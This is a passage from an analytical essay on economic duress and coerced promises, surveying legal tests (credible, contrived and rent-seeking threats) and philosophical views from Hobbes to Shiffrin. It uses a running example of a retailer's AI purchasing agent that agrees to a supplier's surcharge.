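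In France, as in England, the contract stands until the victim has it annulled, but the victim generally has five years from the end of the duress to sue. A French court would be unlikely to hold eight months of silence against the buyers in *North Ocean*. Payment is riskier than silence, because under article 1182 a party confirms the contract if it voluntarily performs once the duress is over, knowing that it could have the contract annulled. A retailer whose agent automatically paid the $10,000 invoice when it fell due would at least face an argument about whether it had given up its right to annul the contract.

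## Why does the law refuse to enforce coerced agreements, and when does refusal hurt the victim?

If the supplier really would have withheld the goods, the retailer saved $100,000 by promising $10,000. Lawyers have offered three reasons for a court to release the retailer from such a good bargain: the threat overbore the retailer's will, the supplier should not profit from its own wrong, and suppliers will make fewer threats if the promises they extract are worthless. Deterrence is the strongest reason, but it works only on threats that the law can discourage. If a supplier cannot afford to deliver at the old price, refusing to enforce the surcharge may lead it to default.

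### Did the victim choose?

American courts have often described duress as a loss of free will, as the Supreme Court did in *Hartsville Oil Mill v. United States* (1926). Kiener and Patterson reject that description in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (2026), because someone who gives up a wallet at gunpoint still weighs two options and picks the less bad one. They quote the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who wrote that "duress is not inconsistent with act and will". The retailer's agent also made a choice when it compared two sums of money.

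Kiener and Patterson use a pair of cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty to argue that duress depends on more than the victim's fear or reluctance. In one, a customer tells the owner of a struggling nightclub that unless he is let into the VIP area, he will stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumors that would also cost the club $1,000. The owner feels the same pressure and gives in both times. Yet only the threat to spread rumors looks like duress, because the customer has no right to lie about the club, whereas he is free to take his money elsewhere.

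Need can leave people with as little choice as a threat does. A cancer patient may agree to chemotherapy because the alternative is an early death, and the consent is still valid. Alan Wertheimer, whose work Kiener and Patterson draw on, explained that people hope never to be in such a position, but if they are, they want to be able to make agreements that others will treat as binding. The same is true of the retailer who lost their stock in a flood.

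But this explanation seems to cover threats too. Someone facing a gunman would also want to be able to make a promise the gunman could rely on. If the law is right to enforce the flooded retailer's promise but not this one, the reason must be what the gunman did, or what other gunmen would do if such promises were binding.

### The threatener's wrong

Kiener and Patterson base their explanation on what the threatener did. They revive an idea from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century theorist of contract, who held that some kinds of wrongdoing make a person unfit to acquire a right. They argue that claiming a contractual right means addressing a demand to a particular person, which requires a certain standing. Someone who gets an agreement by improper means lacks that standing and cannot hold the other party to it.

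This account fits several legal rules. The retailer may still choose to keep the agreement, because only the supplier has lost its standing. If a freight company made the threat without the supplier's knowledge, the supplier has done nothing to disqualify itself. This is roughly the position in English and American law.

The account helps less in deciding which kinds of pressure are wrong. Threats to act unlawfully are fairly easy to classify, but the judges in the Times Travel case disagreed about when a threat to act lawfully is illegitimate. Kiener and Patterson refer to the norms for obtaining consent in each setting, but people in business dispute those norms.

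Kiener and Patterson give the example of a manufacturer that urgently needs a part for a broken machine to fulfil a government contract. Its regular supplier has the part, notices the urgency, and demands five times the usual price. Kiener and Patterson consider this plainly coercive, but the supplier did not cause the breakdown, and an American court might well enforce the price. Wertheimer's argument also favors enforcement, at least if the manufacturer would rather pay than go without the part.

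### Making threats unprofitable

The gunman also differs from the flood in that he responds to incentives. In *Should Contracts Made Under Duress be Enforceable?*, Friedman imagines a mugger who demands $100 for his victim's life. The victim has no cash and offers a cheque. Because the law does not enforce agreements made under duress, the victim can stop payment after getting home. The mugger knows this, so he either refuses the cheque or accepts it, kills the victim anyway, and cashes it before the bank learns of the death.

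Suppose a mugger threatens to kill a victim who can offer only a $100 cheque. At that point, both would be better off if the cheque were binding, because the victim would rather lose $100 than die and the mugger would rather have $100 than kill someone. But making such cheques binding would make mugging more profitable, so more people would be mugged.

Friedman concludes that the right rule depends on how many more threats enforcement would cause and how much it would reduce the harm from each. For muggings, he expects many more threats and only a small reduction in harm, so the law should not enforce the victim's cheque. For a different kind of threat, enforcement could add few threats and greatly reduce the harm from each.

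The damage from encouraging threats includes what people spend on making and avoiding them. Shavell (2007) gives the example of a builder who uses a needlessly expensive method that no other builder knows, so that he can threaten to quit halfway. A shipowner may buy a reserve engine even though rescue is likely. A retailer that expects surcharges before every sale might keep duplicate stock or spend less on advertising the sale.

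Criminal law involves a similar conflict. Levmore and Porat, in *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions*, distinguish between deterring people from making threats and deterring them from carrying those threats out. A severe sentence for kidnapping discourages kidnapping, but it leaves less additional punishment to deter a kidnapper from killing the hostage. In contract law, refusing to enforce the victim's promise discourages the threat but also removes one of the threatener's reasons not to carry it out.

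### A supplier that would rather default

In *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003) argue that this last effect should decide most disputes over changes to a contract. They would enforce any price increase that a supplier obtained by threatening to break the contract, even if the threat was blatantly coercive, as long as it was credible, meaning that the supplier would have carried it out if refused.

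Suppose the retailer has agreed to pay $200,000 for goods worth $300,000 to it, so it loses $100,000 if they aren't delivered. The supplier expected to spend $190,000 on delivering them, but its costs have risen to $216,000, so it would lose $16,000 by delivering at the agreed price. Because the supplier is close to insolvency, it expects defaulting to cost it only about $6,000, whatever damages a court awards. The retailer would spend everything it recovered on lawyers.

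In Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's model, a supplier's threat to break the contract is credible when C − p > D, where C is the supplier's cost of delivering, p is the contract price, and D is what the supplier expects to lose by defaulting. Here C − p is $16,000 and D is $6,000, so the supplier would default. An extra $10,000 is just enough to persuade it to deliver, and the retailer would pay up to $100,000 to get the goods, so there is plenty of room for a deal.

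If the courts will not enforce the surcharge, the supplier knows that the retailer can take the goods and then refuse to pay the extra $10,000. Prepayment does not help, because the retailer could sue to get the money back. The supplier therefore has no reason to ask for more, and it defaults. The retailer loses $100,000 when it could have paid $10,000, so a rule meant to protect the retailer leaves it $90,000 worse off.

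A bluffing supplier might send the same message. Suppose its costs are still $190,000. It earns $10,000 by delivering at the old price and loses $6,000 by defaulting, so the supplier would deliver even if the retailer refused to pay more.

| | Struggling supplier | Bluffing supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers at the old price | Loses $16,000 | Earns $10,000 |
| Defaults | Loses $6,000 | Loses $6,000 |
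| Courts never enforce the surcharge | Defaults, and the retailer loses $100,000 | Delivers at the old price |
| Courts always enforce it | Delivers for an extra $10,000 if the retailer agrees, and otherwise defaults | Collects an extra $10,000 if the retailer believes the threat |
| Courts enforce it only if the threat was credible | Delivers for an extra $10,000 | Delivers at the old price |

If courts enforced every surcharge, a retailer that could not tell the two suppliers apart would pay whenever it thought the chance of a real default was above one in ten. If courts enforce only surcharges backed by credible threats, the retailer can agree to every demand and let a court examine the supplier's costs later. The bluffing supplier expects to lose in court, so it has no reason to make the demand.

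Courts will sometimes misjudge costs. If they mistakenly strike down one genuine surcharge in five, the struggling supplier needs a promise of $12,500, because it can expect to collect only 80% of it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar show that the most the retailer would promise rises in the same proportion, so the deal still goes ahead. Mistakes in the bluffing supplier's favor do more damage, because they encourage it to bluff.

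They also argue that courts should stop asking whether the victim had a reasonable alternative, because a buyer with a better option would have taken it, so any buyer that agreed to pay more must have lacked one. This assumes that buyers look for alternatives before they agree. A hasty purchasing agent may not, so the question still has some use.

In *Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco* (1990), Galtaco had a three-year contract to supply Kelsey-Hayes with parts for car brakes. Two years in, Galtaco was losing money and threatened to shut down unless Kelsey-Hayes paid 30% more. Kelsey-Hayes agreed, and a month later it agreed to another 30%, but it later refused to pay either increase. A federal court sided with Kelsey-Hayes, mainly because a shutdown would have left it unable to supply the carmakers. But Galtaco's board had already decided to close the business. Galtaco apparently stayed open only because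 of the higher price, and it closed when the contract ended. A supplier in that position that expected to lose in court would close at once, and the buyer would get no parts.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that buyers may not invest more if courts protect them from surcharges, because they have at least as much reason to worry about default. A retailer deciding how much to spend on advertising its sale would probably be more put off by the risk of having no goods to sell than by the risk of paying an extra $10,000.

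They also suggest that a retailer who learns that the supplier's costs have risen can limit what it pays by volunteering the $10,000 that makes delivery worthwhile. The supplier's threat to default unless the retailer pays $40,000 is then no longer credible, because the supplier already prefers to deliver. This works only if the retailer has a good idea of the supplier's costs and a court is willing to enforce the offer.

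### When the threat itself can be deterred

The mugger's threat may also be credible, since he might really shoot if the victim refuses to pay. But if muggers know they can't collect on promises, some will not go out mugging. In *Credible Coercion* (2004), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that releasing the victim from the promise can help when the law can deter people from making the threat. They also accept that a supplier might make its own threat credible, for example by inflating its costs or borrowing so heavily that it could never pay damages. If courts could detect this, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would have them refuse to enforce the surcharge.

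This exception covers many threats. The struggling supplier's costs rose regardless of the law on surcharges, and a ban on demanding more money would not lower them. Many other suppliers, though, make threats only because doing so gets them more money.

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, bases his test on this difference. A threat is contrived if its maker would not have done the threatened act had threatening been impossible. It is credible if its maker would do the act after making the threat and being refused. Elhauge would release the victim of a contrived threat from the agreement, however credible the threat was.

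The two tests disagree when making a threat gives the supplier a new reason to carry it out. Suppose the goods are due two weeks before the sale, and the supplier with the low costs holds them back one day at a time. Each day of delay costs the supplier $500 and the retailer $5,000 in lost preparation. The supplier expects the retailer to give in within three days, so it risks about $1,500 to gain $10,000. Every morning it has good reason to wait another day. Its threat is credible, but it would have delivered on time without the hope of a surcharge.

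Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar recognise that a supplier can make a credible threat by withholding goods in stages like this. Elhauge objects that enforcing the resulting surcharge only encourages suppliers to use the tactic. Refusing to enforce the surcharge would remove the supplier's reason to start withholding goods, and the retailer would get them on time at the old price.

Reputation causes a further problem for the credibility test. A supplier might carry out a costly threat to convince other customers that it will carry out future ones. But that reputation is valuable only if courts will enforce the surcharges those customers later agree to, so the threat is credible if courts enforce them and not credible if courts refuse. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's test is to enforce when the threat is credible and refuse when it is not. Either rule therefore satisfies the test, which gives a court no reason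 to prefer one over the other. Elhauge avoids this circularity by asking what the supplier would have done if it could not make threats, since it could not then build a reputation for carrying them out.

Elhauge argues that banning contrived threats would not block useful changes to contracts, because a party can pay for a useful change without threatening anyone. If different packaging would save the supplier $15,000 and cost the retailer $5,000, the supplier can offer the retailer $6,000 to accept it. If a change is worth less to the supplier than it costs the retailer, the two of them together are better off without it.

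A threat can also be partly contrived. Elhauge discusses a Restatement example in which metal prices have risen and a seller of castings demands 75 cents each instead of the agreed 50. Other sellers charge 55 cents but would take several months to deliver. The seller might really have stopped supplying at 50 cents, but it would presumably have continued at 55. Elhauge would treat the demand for 75 as contrived. By the same reasoning, the struggling supplier could enforce a surcharge of $10,000 but not one of $40,000. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would also let courts limit the increase, though they worry that judges would set the limit wrongly.

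The two sides also disagree about what courts already do. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think judges focus on the victim's lack of alternatives and so release buyers from most surcharges. Elhauge thinks the requirement of an improper threat already separates contrived threats from genuine warnings. The Restatement mostly supports Elhauge, since it lets a builder who hits unexpected rock insist on a reasonable price increase. *Kelsey-Hayes* illustrates the problem Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe. A struggling supplier that read both the Restatement and *Kelsey-Hayes* could not be sure of keeping its $10,000.

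### Threats made only to move money

Economists use the term rent-seeking for efforts to take wealth from others instead of producing it. In *Duress as Rent-Seeking* (Minnesota Law Review), Seidenfeld and Mungan propose that a threat is wrongful when rent-seeking motivates it. Suppose a homeowner tells a neighbor that she will plant trees in her yard unless he pays her. Under their test, his promise to pay is binding if she likes trees, but he can escape it if she has no use for them and only wants his money.

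Their companion paper, *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress* (2015), applies the idea to people who spend money to make a threat believable. If they spent it solely to transfer wealth to themselves, the victim should be able to set the agreement aside. A supplier that borrows heavily just to make default cheap would lose its surcharge.

Taken literally, the principle would forbid haggling. A bookseller who turns down $5 for a book she values at $3 is only trying to get more of the buyer's money. Seidenfeld and Mungan make an exception for refusing an offer, because haggling is the most efficient way for people to find out whether a deal would benefit them both. The exception also protects someone who hoards water and sells it at an extreme price during a hurricane, since the seller is only threatening not to sell.

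Bayern (2015), in *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress*, thinks this test gets the cases backwards. The neighbor can calmly decide whether a clear view is worth the money, but he may escape his promise, while the hurricane victim, who has almost no choice, must keep hers. Bayern also doubts that a court could apply the test. The homeowner can always say that she likes trees, which would be hard to disprove. She could even learn to like them, which would make her threat legitimate.

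Bayern also objects, to this test and the other two, that a fixed price is supposed to put the risk of rising costs on the supplier. If the supplier can enforce a surcharge whenever default would be cheaper than delivery, the retailer loses much of the protection it bargained for. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would reply that the retailer lost that protection when the supplier became unable to pay damages. Refusing to enforce the surcharge doesn't restore the protection, because the supplier then defaults.

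That reply is convincing when the supplier is nearly insolvent. It is weaker when the supplier risks little by defaulting only because lawsuits are slow and expensive, since faster courts or larger damages might get the goods delivered at the old price. Bayern would have courts consider how much circumstances have changed, which risks the original contract covered, what options the threat left the buyer, and whether the seller acted in good faith. This approach is closer to how judges reason, but makes outcomes harder to predict.

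### The same cases under each test

The three tests give the same result for the struggling supplier, the simple bluff, and Elhauge's variation on *Alaska Packers*. In that variation, the fishermen, who have no money to pay damages, demand $100 for the season because another company in Alaska has offered them $90. They would have left for the better job even if they could not ask for a raise, so the promise of $100 should bind the company.

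Scholars disagree about *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971). Austin was supplying gear parts that Loral needed for Navy radar sets. When Loral won a second Navy contract, it told Austin that it would order only the parts for which Austin was the lowest bidder. Austin threatened to stop deliveries under the first contract unless Loral ordered all the parts from it and paid more for those in the first contract, including parts already delivered. Loral agreed and later sued, and New York's highest court found duress. Austin had blamed rising costs for the price increase, but Elhauge doubts this because a firm that loses money on each part would not usually insist on making more of them.

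Seidenfeld and Mungan consider a variation in which the second order would let Austin buy better machines and make every part more cheaply. They would then find no duress, because Austin's demand would create some wealth as well as transfer it. The threat would still be contrived under Elhauge's test if Austin would otherwise have kept delivering. Austin could have used its lower costs to underbid its rivals for the second order. Bayern also rejects Seidenfeld and Mungan's answer, arguing that a small gain in efficiency should not excuse a threat whose main effect is to take money from the other side.

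| Case | Credible-threat test | Contrived-threat test | Rent-seeking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling supplier asks for $10,000 | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce |
| Bluffing supplier asks for $10,000 | Release | Release | Release |
| Low-cost supplier withholds goods day by day | Enforce | Release | Release |
| Supplier borrows heavily to make default cheap | Release, if the court can detect it | Release | Release |
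| Fishermen have a rival offer of $90 | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce |
| Austin would save money by making more parts | Enforce if it would have stopped deliveries | Release, if it would otherwise have delivered | Enforce |

To apply the credibility test, a court needs to know the supplier's costs, the contract price and what default would have cost the supplier. The cost of default depends on the supplier's assets, how long a lawsuit would take, how little the retailer would accept to settle, and which of the retailer's losses the supplier would legally have to pay. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar suggest simple presumptions, such as treating a threat as credible if the supplier was insolvent.

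Elhauge's test requires much the same figures, plus a judgment about what the supplier would have done if it could not threaten anyone. The best evidence would date from before the demand, like the Galtaco board's decision to close. If an AI agent made the demand, a court might be able to run the agent again with the same costs and no option of asking for more. That would show what the agent would have done, though perhaps not what its owner would have. Elhauge also accepts that some people would carry out a threat out of anger alone. But anger is easy to fake, so he supports requiring an objective reason, even though this rule will occasionally reject a genuine warning.

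The rent-seeking test requires a court to work out what the threatened act was worth to the person threatening it, and why that person made any earlier investments that strengthened the threat. A supplier's accounts and emails might be enough to show this, but the only evidence that a homeowner really wants trees may be her own word.

The retailer's agent will have little of this information a few days before the sale. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would have the agent agree at once and let a court examine the supplier's books afterward. But the parties may never go to court over $10,000, in which case the retailer may end up judging whether the threat was a bluff, even though it would save money by deciding that it was.

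## Is a coerced promise morally binding?

Even if neither side goes to court over the $10,000, the retailer has to decide whether it ought to pay. Philosophers have long asked the same question about promises made to robbers, and most now think the victim owes the robber nothing. They disagree about why, and about whether the victim has any reason to keep the promise. The retailer's best reason for refusing to pay is that the supplier got the promise through a threat. That reason does not apply when the promise was made to somebody innocent.

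### Robbers, surgeons and highwaymen

Thomas Hobbes thought that promises made out of fear are binding. In *Leviathan* (1651, "Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts"), he argues that a captive who promises a ransom for his life must pay it, because he has received his life in exchange. Hobbes also believed that conquered people submit to their rulers out of fear, so if fear cancelled promises, they would owe those rulers no obedience.

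The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes a related rule from the same chapter, that fear can undo a covenant only if its cause arises after the parties made it. Hobbes reasoned that whatever failed to stop a man from promising should not stop him from performing. The retailer's agent knew about the threat when it agreed, so under this rule it could not use the threat as an excuse later. But Hobbes also held that someone who promises money to a thief must pay only until the civil law releases him. The law of duress now does that, so in a country with such a law, even Hobbes would let the retailer set the surcharge aside.

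David Hume, in his *Treatise* (1739–40), compared a promise to a robber with a wounded man's promise to a surgeon. Both men promise money to save their lives, and Hume saw no deep difference between force and other motives of hope or fear. Yet people think the surgeon should get his fee and the robber should not. Hume explained this by the public interest. He regarded promising as a human convention, so it could have whatever exceptions made it more useful. People need surgeons to come when called but gain nothing from encouraging robbers. The same reasoning distinguishes the supplier that replaces flooded stock from the one that holds back goods it has already sold.

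In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith considers a traveller who has promised money to a highwayman under threat. Smith thought it absurd to suppose that the highwayman may use force to collect it, but he found it harder to settle whether a traveller who cares about his own honor should pay. He thought a gentleman who promised five pounds and did not pay would deserve some blame, but that it would be ridiculous to hand over a hundred thousand pounds, even for someone who could afford it. Smith thought no general rule could determine where to draw the line between these sums, and that breaking such a promise always brings some dishonor.

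Smith's answer matches how many people feel, but if honorable people pay small sums, others have a reason to demand them. To a large retailer, $10,000 is closer to Smith's five pounds than to his hundred thousand, and a supplier could demand it before every sale.

A century after Smith, Sidgwick reported in *Methods of Ethics* that people still disputed how far promises obtained by "fraud or force" bind. He was troubled by matters of degree, since a lie may be the only reason for a promise or one of several, and sometimes a seller conceals something without lying. He expected similar difficulties when illegal intimidation was part of the reason. Judges later faced the same problem in *Barton v Armstrong*, where death threats were only one reason for signing.

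### What promising is for

Chwang's argument begins with the mail-in mugger, who finds that his victim has no cash and makes him promise to send some. Suppose an Oxfam fundraiser stops the same person in the street and gets a promise of the same amount. The fundraiser has much better reason than the mugger to expect the money. Chwang gives two explanations for the difference: the promise to the mugger adds no moral reason to pay, and it is poor evidence that the victim will pay.

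The first explanation, according to Chwang, is that people value promising because it lets them take on obligations by choice. Someone who promises to help a friend move, for example, creates a duty that did not exist before. When a gunman forces someone to promise, he is imposing the duty on her, so the reason people value promising gives no support for treating her promise as binding. Chwang therefore rejects the view that a coerced promise has some moral weight that the wrong of coercion outweighs. He takes "promises bind" to be short for "uncoerced promises bind", so a coerced promise has no weight to begin with.

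Chwang's own example of the diabetic complicates this explanation. The diabetic has about as little choice as the mugger's victim, yet Chwang thinks the promise to pay for the orange juice is binding. He could reply, as he does when comparing threats with job offers, that a coercer interferes with the victim's situation in an unwelcome way and removes the option she would have taken, which was to keep both her money and her life. The shopkeeper doesn't take away any option the diabetic already had.

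This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it concerns the other party's behavior more than the promisor's freedom. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) raises a related worry about circular reasoning. If we call a choice unfree mainly because someone coerced it, the lack of freedom cannot also explain what was wrong with the coercion.

Chwang's second explanation is that a promise is usually evidence of what the speaker intends, but a promise made at gunpoint is weak evidence because almost anyone would make it. The victim may even be unable to intend to keep it. Chwang compares the victim to a person in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, who will receive a large sum at midnight if she intends at that moment to drink a toxin the next morning that is painful but does no lasting harm. Kavka thought a rational person would foresee that she would have no reason to drink once she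 had the money, and so could not form the intention. Others, including David Gauthier, think she could.

Chwang doesn't take a side, because the mugger has a more practical problem. He can't tell what his victim intends unless she is a bad liar. A supplier that could run a copy of the retailer's agent might learn more about the agent's intentions than the mugger can about his victim's.

Even so, Chwang does not think the mugger is foolish to ask for a promise. He loses little by asking, and his victim may believe she has to keep her word.

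### Surrenders and shoplifters

Several philosophers have described coerced promises that they think do bind. In John Deigh's example, the winning side in a war threatens to annihilate the losers unless they promise to lay down their arms for good. In David Owens's, a judge threatens a criminal with punishment to make him promise to reform.

Chwang first questions whether anyone in these cases is relying on a promise. The victor keeps its army and the judge can still send the criminal to jail, so both can keep making threats. To test the promise by itself, we have to imagine that they can no longer do so. Chwang then asks whether the victor and the judge had a right to do what they threatened.

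Suppose a court tells a shoplifter to promise to stop stealing or be executed. The court has no right to execute him, so Chwang says the promise creates no new obligation. If the man steals again, he is guilty of theft but not of breaking his word. Now suppose the court threatens a week in jail, which it may rightly impose. Chwang counts this as an offer, because the man can avoid a punishment he was due. The promise is therefore not coerced, and it binds him.

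Chwang treats surrender the same way. Nazi Germany had no right to annihilate France, so French citizens could join the resistance despite the surrender agreement. But a country that started an unjust war and surrendered to an opponent with the right to go on fighting would have to keep its promise.

Chwang says his argument works whether we compare a proposal with what would otherwise happen or with what ought to happen. The French example suggests the argument needs the second comparison. Germany would otherwise have kept fighting, so by the first comparison it was offering France something better. The promise would then bind, which Chwang wants to avoid.

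Under the second comparison, the argument gives a clear answer for the retailer. The supplier had no right to withhold goods it had agreed to deliver, so the promise of $10,000 carries no moral weight. The answer is less clear for the travel agent Times Travel, because its contract allowed the airline to cut its tickets. Someone who thinks the airline was morally wrong to use that power against a dependent agent could still call its proposal a threat. Chwang's argument cannot settle whether the airline was wrong, because it assumes an answer to that question.

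### Would a victim want to be able to bind herself?

The most serious objection to Chwang is that victims may need binding promises. A mugger who can't count on being paid later might shoot. Chwang makes four replies:

- Refusing to enforce coerced promises often helps victims, since a mugger who finds no cash may just walk away. Any exception would also give coercers a reason to make worse threats until they qualified for it.
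- Courts don't enforce ordinary promises between friends either, so the objection is really about contracts.
- The law could enforce some coerced promises to protect victims, even if those promises had no moral force.
- If courts did enforce the promise, the threat of a lawsuit would explain why the mugger relies on it.

The last three replies separate morality from law, but the objection does not depend on legal enforcement. The struggling supplier would lose less by defaulting than by delivering at the old price. Suppose it can't sue for a surcharge, but knows that the retailer's owner always does what she thinks she is obliged to do. It will ship for an extra $10,000 if it believes she will feel bound to pay. If she accepts Chwang's view, and the supplier knows this, it won't ship and she will lose $100,000. She would be better off if her promise had moral force.

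Only the first reply, Chwang's, addresses this case, and it has the same limits as the deterrence argument in law. It therefore succeeds for threats made to extract money, but not for threats that nobody can deter.

He could answer that the struggling supplier is warning the retailer about its own finances, so the retailer's promise is forced rather than coerced. That would save his claim that coerced promises never bind. But then the retailer would need to see the supplier's accounts to know whether the retailer's promise was binding.

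### An obligation to someone with no right to it

Margaret Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, argues that coerced agreements do create obligations, though of a special kind. Her argument rests on the view that an agreement is a joint decision. Suppose Mike and Jane agree that he will walk their dog at three and she will feed it at five. If Jane had decided alone to feed the dog, she could change her mind. Because she and Mike decided together, neither can cancel the decision without the other, which Gilbert compares to a lock that needs two keys.

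For Gilbert, this shared commitment is the only source of the obligation, so it doesn't matter why the parties agreed or whether the agreement is important. Two friends who agree that one will say "Bip" and the other "Bop" are bound in the same way, and so are people who agree under threat, as long as they really decide to agree. A woman who signs a contract at gunpoint has decided to agree to it, but a woman who signs because a trickster pretended to want her autograph has not.

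Gilbert does not conclude that victims should always keep coerced promises. In her main example, Ben agrees to marry Emily while Emily's father points a shotgun at him. Gilbert thinks Ben has an obligation to keep his word, but the father may have no moral right to insist on it and no grounds to complain if Ben doesn't. In another example, an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he ransacks the house. Gilbert says Emily may have a moral duty to escape as soon as he leaves the room.

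Chwang accepts that a person can make a promise under coercion, but denies that the promise has any moral force. In his version of the shotgun wedding, Emily is pregnant with Ben's child, and her father threatens Ben into promising to marry her. The father is terminally ill and will die before the wedding day, so he can't enforce the promise. Ben may have other reasons to marry Emily, but if he doesn't, Chwang holds that breaking the promise is not a further wrong.

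This disagreement makes little difference to whether the retailer should pay the $10,000. An obligation that also exists in the "Bip" and "Bop" case is a weak reason to pay a large sum to someone with no right to it. Gilbert may be correct that the retailer would break an agreement by refusing. Her view has partial support in law, since the contract is voidable, not void, but the victim can cancel it without the other side's consent.

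Gilbert also explains why someone might coerce an agreement. People who think they have an obligation often act on it, even when they have good reason not to. An agent trained to keep every agreement would be an especially good target for coercion.

### Promises that the victim proposes

The contemporary philosopher Seana Shiffrin draws a distinction similar to Smith's between the highwayman's rights and the traveller's honor. In her view, a coercer never gains a right to have the promise kept, but the victim may still have a moral reason to keep it if she came up with the promise herself.

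Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, gives the example of a racketeer who tells a shop owner to promise $500 a week in protection money or risk arson. If she agrees, he has scripted the promise and she owes nothing. But suppose she refuses, says she needs a new clerk, and promises to hire his son if he leaves the shop alone. Shiffrin calls this an initiated promise and thinks it has substantial moral force.

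Shiffrin gives several reasons for this view. The shop owner helped to decide how the conflict would end, and by accepting her terms the racketeer acknowledged that her view counts. If she then keeps her word, she gives the two of them some basis for trust and shows him that he can still have a place among people who deal honestly. Shiffrin does not think courts should enforce the promise, because that would put the community's power behind the racketeer.

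The distinction is hard to apply to a negotiation. If a supplier demands $10,000 and the retailer's agent accepts, the supplier has scripted the promise. If the agent instead offers to feature the supplier's products on its website, the agent has initiated the promise. It is unclear which kind of promise the agent makes if it haggles the supplier down from $15,000 to $10,000, or if the supplier says only "Make it worth our while." Shiffrin counts promises that the coercer dictates indirectly as scripted, which may cover the last case, but counteroffers are common in negotiations. If every counteroffer gave the victim a reason to perform, an extortionist would do better to let the victim propose the price.

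Saprai (2019), in *Promising Under Duress*, argues that Shiffrin should have gone further. He defends a view he finds in Hobbes, that a coerced promise gives even the coercer a right to performance. He thinks that legal and moral practice support this view and that it makes moral progress between the parties more likely. His legal evidence is that a contract made under duress is voidable, not void. If courts treat the contract as valid until the victim objects, he argues, the promise must have had some force to begin with. That force may also help the victim escape, because it gives the coercer some reason to accept her word.

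Shiffrin replies that a right of this kind would be hard to limit if the coercion itself doesn't defeat it. The victim can't be released just by changing her mind, or it would hardly be a promise. If she is released whenever keeping the promise is burdensome, the right is nearly worthless, because coercers usually demand burdensome things. If she is released only when the burden is extreme, a coercer can gain by keeping his demands just below that level. This last point also counts against Smith's view of the five pounds.

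She also has a better explanation of why the contract is voidable. In *Austin v. Loral*, the supplier of radar parts used a threat to obtain a second order. A void order would not have bound Austin, but because the order was voidable, Loral could either cancel it or insist on delivery. The rule makes sense as a way to give the victim that choice, even if Austin had no right to performance. A voidable promise also does little to help victims escape, because a coercer who knows that the victim can cancel has little reason to rely on it.

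### When the promise is to someone innocent

Sometimes the person who makes the threat is not the person who receives the promise. In Chwang's example, Arnold coerces Bill into promising to help Charlie move house, and Charlie knows nothing about the threat. Chwang says Bill's promise has no moral force, because Arnold forced it on him. But Charlie now reasonably counts on Bill, so Bill has a moral reason not to let him down.

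To show that these are two different reasons, Chwang describes a man who never promised to help his neighbor move but knows that the neighbor reasonably believes he did. The neighbor's reliance gives the man a reason to help. Chwang then describes a woman who promised to help a friend but has forgotten. If she learns that her friend is relying on her, she has the same reason as the man, and when she learns that she did promise, she has a second one. Bill's position is like the man's.

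The difference matters most when there is still time to warn the other person. If Bill phones Charlie the same evening and explains, Charlie can ask someone else, and Bill loses most of his reason to help. If the promise itself were binding, Bill would still need Charlie to release him.

The same applies to a retailer that signs a contract with an unsuspecting supplier because a freight company has threatened to destroy the retailer's stock. On Chwang's view, the retailer could cancel at once with an explanation, but if it waited until the supplier had bought materials, it would have a moral reason to perform or to cover the supplier's loss. American law can protect the supplier earlier, once it has made its own promise in return.

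Accounts based on the promisee's conduct are also more favorable to the supplier. Kiener and Patterson hold that a coercer loses the standing to demand performance. Charlie has done nothing to lose that standing, so on their account he can hold Bill to the promise from the start. Gilbert's account seems to give the same result, because Bill and Charlie have made a joint decision and Charlie has done nothing wrong.

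Consent raises a similar problem. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, say everyone agrees that consent is invalid when the coercer receives it. They propose that coercion can sometimes leave consent partly valid. A similar view of promises might require Bill to spend a tedious afternoon carrying boxes but not to miss a day's pay. That seems reasonable, since neither he nor Charlie caused the trouble and one of them has to bear the burden. In practice, Chwang's view will often lead to the same conclusion, because people tend to rely on a promise almost immediately, if only by no longer looking for other help.

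### Promises an agent makes for someone else

These philosophers mostly had in mind a victim who makes a promise for herself. In the retailer's case, software makes the promise and the retailer has to pay. An argument that depends on the victim's fear does not apply to an agent that compares two sums without fear. Chwang's argument about choice can still apply, but the relevant choice is the retailer's.

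Allowing an agent to bargain does not mean accepting whatever other people can extort from it. The supplier might say that the retailer chose freely, because it authorized its agent to make deals months earlier, when nobody was threatening it, and knew that some deals would be disappointing. But the supplier used the retailer's $100,000 loss to get the promise, and the retailer never agreed to that.

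It also matters where in the process the coercion happened. Chwang imagines an employer who forces a messenger at gunpoint to deliver a job contract to someone who then freely signs it. The signer is bound even though the messenger was coerced. Similarly, suppose a supplier bullies a retailer's buying agent into forwarding a proposal. If the retailer's manager knows what happened, has time to consider other sellers, and approves the deal anyway, the retailer has made an ordinary promise.

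Kiener and Patterson's argument needs the least adjustment, because it depends on what the supplier did. A supplier that threatens to withhold goods it owes acts the same way whether a person or a program answers the message.

Shiffrin's reasons are harder to apply to an AI agent. If the agent comes up with the idea of offering website space instead of cash, the retailer did not write those terms and may not know about them until the supplier tries to collect. Keeping the promise may also do little to rebuild trust if another program made the threat and nobody at the supplier has read the exchange.

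An innocent party's reliance matters just as much when an AI agent makes the commitment. If a supplier buys materials because a retailer's agent has placed an order, and the retailer then backs out, the supplier loses the same amount whether or not it knew it was dealing with software.

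## Does it pay to be known for keeping promises made under threat?

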